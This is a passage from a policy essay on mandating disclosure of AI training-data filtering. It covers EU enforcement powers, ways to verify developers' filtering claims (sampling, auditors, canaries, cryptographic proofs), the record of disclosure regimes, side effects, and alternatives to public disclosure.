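The EU has much stronger powers. The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict market access as well as impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). GRIP, a compliance news service, reports over 30 recipients. A Spanish technology blog, in *Bruselas manda sus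 primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), says some questions were aimed especially at providers that had published no training summary.

The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on models. Whistleblowers could be especially useful, because a developer's staff may be the only people who know that it used a different filter from the one it described.

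Investigations could take years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that under draft EU rules, certain investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years. A filtering law would therefore need to set how long developers must keep their raw text and removal logs, because investigators couldn't check a retention rate without them.

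### How someone could check a filtering claim

The simplest way to check a disclosure is for a regulator to read the developer's code and logs. This can confirm that a described filter exists and uses the stated threshold. But a developer could hand over code it never used, or leave a filter out of the files.

Re-running the filter is a stronger check. An inspector draws random pages from the raw collection, applies the filter and compares the results with the logged decisions. If a fraction f of those decisions is false, the chance that n random checks miss every false one is

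(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are false, a random check of 300 has about a 5% chance of missing all the false ones. Retention rates are also easy to test. If a developer claims to have kept 90% of a dialect's pages but really kept 80%, a random sample of 400 gives an estimate within about four percentage points of the true rate.

This works best for filters that process each page separately. Duplicate removal compares pages with each other, so the inspector would also need the fingerprints of the whole collection.

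A dishonest developer could still defeat the check by filtering twice. Suppose it collects 1,000 pages in a dialect, secretly discards 600, and presents the other 400 as its raw collection. Its declared filter then keeps 360. The developer reports a retention rate of 90%, and re-running the filter gives the same figure, but the true rate is 36%. An inspector could catch this by comparing the "raw" pages with Common Crawl, if that was the source. If the developer crawled the web itself, there may be no independent copy to compare them with.

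Officials who lack the skill or time for these checks could appoint auditors bound by confidentiality. Shen and colleagues cite a similar arrangement in a lawsuit against OpenAI, where a ruling let copyright owners inspect training data. They warn that an inspector who searches only for exact strings would miss paraphrases and translations. Auditors can also check only the files they receive, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

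Tests of the finished model can cast doubt on some of a developer's claims about filtering. If a model fluently answers specialist questions on a subject that its developer says it filtered out, the filter probably failed or later training restored the knowledge. A model's failure to answer is only weak evidence that the filter worked, because refusal training can have the same effect. Canaries, which are unique made-up passages inserted into data to see whether a model learns them, might improve these tests. A regulator could in principle add canaries in several dialects to a raw collection and later test which ones got through the filter. But developers might spot and remove them, and Shen and colleagues list making canaries persistent and easy to detect as open research problems.

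### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography could reduce the need to trust either the developer or an inspector. A developer publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes a dataset without revealing it. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a calculation on the committed data was correct while keeping the data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one such system, ZkAudit, in which auditors can request the result of any function of the committed data and model. An auditor could, for example, request a count of the documents in each language. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) reports that audits with ZkAudit cost between $108 and $8,456, but describes proofs of training as feasible only for limited models.

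It is difficult to prove how a large model was trained. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Pretraining involves a vast number of steps, each more demanding than a step of this fine-tuning.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster system with a weaker guarantee. It records a fingerprint of the model and data at every training step and replays a random 1% of steps to check them. It slowed the training of a two-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. When enough text was added, removed or substituted to matter for poisoning, the system detected the change with near certainty. An outsider can also use it to ask whether a given text was in the training data.

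That could help confirm that a developer left certain hazardous documents out. However, checking that a document is absent requires access to the training data as well as the model, and commercial developers rarely give that access. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't tamper with the disguised software that signs the records.

The bigger obstacle is that the system covers only training, which starts after most filtering has finished. Balan and colleagues say the whole field lacks a way to verify how training data is selected from raw data. They suggest proving that an AI filter classified each item correctly. At one second per page, proofs for 10 billion pages would take over 300 years of machine time, so a practical scheme would probably have to cover only a random sample of the filter's decisions. Even then, a developer could discard text before making the first commitment.

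| Method | Maturity in December 2026 | What a dishonest developer could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting code and logs | Ready, and EU officials have the powers, but expert staff are scarce | A filter missing from the files |
| Re-running filters on a sample | Ready for rules and classifiers, harder for duplicate removal | Earlier filtering of the "raw" collection |
| Auditors under confidentiality | Courts have allowed similar inspections | Anything outside the files it provides |
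| Testing the finished model | Useful for large gaps in knowledge, unreliable for single documents | Most filters, because other causes can produce the same answers |
| Cryptographic proofs | Prototypes, tested on pretraining runs of up to two billion parameters | Filtering before the first commitment |

A regulator could therefore check most retention rates today by re-running the filters on a sample and comparing the source with a public crawl. The sixth premise holds for disclosures of retention rates if the law gives someone access to the raw text, but not for a public statement that nobody has the right to check against that text.

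### When disclosure changes conduct

Other disclosure regimes have a mixed record. Shen and colleagues mention US home loans, where some 50 forms overwhelmed borrowers and did not curb predatory lending. They also cite Fung and colleagues, who analysed 18 transparency policies and found that disclosure works when it changes what its users do and their actions in turn change what the disclosing companies do. Companies may also respond in unhelpful ways. After US law made sesame a labelled allergen, more products listed it, partly because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out.

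Few consumers would choose a chatbot by its retention rates, but a hospital buying a system for Somali-speaking patients might, and a journalist might use the rates to compare several developers. Shen and colleagues doubt that buyers have real alternatives, because most developers train on as much of the web as they can. This worry applies less to filters than to sources, because developers' filters rank the same pages very differently. Lowering a filter's threshold for one language is also much easier than replacing a source.

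Examining what a filter removes can lead a developer to correct it. The Jais team changed its cut-offs after reading the Arabic text that its rules had rejected, although this team already had a strong interest in Arabic. Public criticism seems to have had less effect. Four years after Dodge and colleagues showed that C4's word list had uneven effects, most of the filters that Deas and colleagues tested still disfavoured pages labelled African American English.

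The approaching EU fines affected whether large companies published summaries, but there is no comparable evidence that publishing a summary has led any company to change a filter.

A badly designed duty could also encourage developers to game it. A developer could raise the share of a dialect's pages it reports keeping by keeping spam in that dialect, or by keeping good pages but giving them a weight near zero. Reading a sample of the kept pages would expose the spam, and counting pages by their final weight would prevent the second trick.

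### Side effects

A precise statement can turn out to be false, so lawyers have reason to prefer a vague one. OpenAI, for example, says its measures "may include" classifiers. Under AB 2013, Google posted a single brief statement covering products from advertising and search to YouTube and Gemini. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's AB 2013 document more detailed, but still not specific enough to change how developers use data. Requiring developers to report numbers, such as the percentage of a language's pages they kept, would help because it would leave less room for vague wording.

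Disclosure can also expose developers to legal liability. A developer that reports removing 70% of pages from known piracy sites has admitted to keeping the other 30%, and copyright owners could use that admission in court. A report on personal data carries a similar risk under privacy law. Shen and colleagues think some developers may rationally break a weak disclosure law to avoid these larger liabilities. Retention rates by dialect or region would be less risky because they reveal little about who owns the text.

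A disclosure duty may be harder for small developers to meet. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz argue that the EU summary is manageable, because small research and open-source teams had completed it while the largest companies had published nothing. But the summary requires few facts about filters, so its completion by small teams is weak evidence of how much work a retention table would take.

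A rough calculation suggests that the table would be practical to produce. Covering 100 groups and subjects with 1,000 pages each means judging 100,000 pages, and Hugging Face had a language model rate more than four times as many to build FineWeb-Edu. Rare groups add some work, because finding 1,000 pages in a dialect that makes up 0.03% of a crawl means scanning over three million. A small team that starts from someone else's filtered dataset may not have the raw text, so a law would have to let it rely on the original publisher's figures.

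Citing research on restaurant hygiene grades, Shen and colleagues warn that policing disclosures can also divert officials' attention from more harmful practices.

### Alternatives to public disclosure

| Option | Who learns about the filters or their effects | Can someone check it? | How it might change conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | Regulators | Yes, if officials can re-run the filters | Questions, orders and fines |
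| Vetted researcher access | Researchers, then the public | Yes, because researchers do their own counting | Published findings |
| Mandatory outside testing | Testers, customers and the public | Yes, for whatever the tests cover | Customers compare models, or regulators set minimum standards |
| Standard table of retention rates | The public, with help from specialists | Yes, if an inspector can sample the raw text | Developers must measure losses, and outsiders can compare them |
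| No new duty | EU regulators and some customers | Only where the EU's existing powers reach | EU enforcement and competition |

Confidential filings to a regulator can include even code and filters for hazardous content, and officials can demand changes without waiting for customer pressure. Balan and colleagues suggest a related arrangement in which regulators would check cryptographic proofs privately and issue certificates. But confidential filing depends on the regulator's skill and willingness to act, and outsiders can't tell whether the regulator has done its job.

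Vetted researchers are the most likely to find problems that the people who wrote the disclosure form didn't anticipate. Almost everything known about uneven filtering comes from studies, such as the audits of C4, in which researchers had both the filters and the text. But access takes time to arrange, and a few approved teams could examine only a few models.

The case for mandatory outside testing is that it measures what people actually experience, whichever stage of training caused it. Cryptography is closer to being useful here than for filters. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), Liang, Guo and colleagues describe a system in which a developer commits to a model before an auditor chooses the test text. The developer then proves the model's loss on that text without revealing its weights. The auditor could request the gap

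L(S₀) − L(S₁)

where L is the loss and S₀ and S₁ are texts from two groups, such as speakers of two dialects. In a prototype, proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion parameters and 512 tokens of text. But tests reveal only what someone thought to test, and they are a poor guide to a model that a customer will train further.

A standard table of retention rates would give the public comparable numbers while revealing little about how a filter works. Developers would have to measure losses that most now have no duty to measure. *Recommendations* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) proposes more structured questions and a central website for the EU summaries, and such a table would suit both.

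Its weak point is labelling groups, because dialect classifiers can be very unreliable. A regulator could avoid this by supplying pages that native speakers had already checked and asking each developer what share its filters would keep. The developer would have to fix its filters before seeing the pages, as in the system of Liang and colleagues, because otherwise it could program them to let those pages through.

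The strongest argument against a new duty is that the EU's existing one has barely taken effect, and the AI Office could already ask signatories of the Code of Practice what share of their data they kept after filtering. The Commission is reviewing whether copyright holders get enough information about training data and may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). A law written now might suit future models poorly, as developers rely more on synthetic text and less on filtered web pages.

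Waiting is reasonable if the AI Office uses its powers to request retention rates and publishes some of what it learns, but it is not obliged to do either. The case for waiting is even weaker in California, which has no equivalent of the AI Office.
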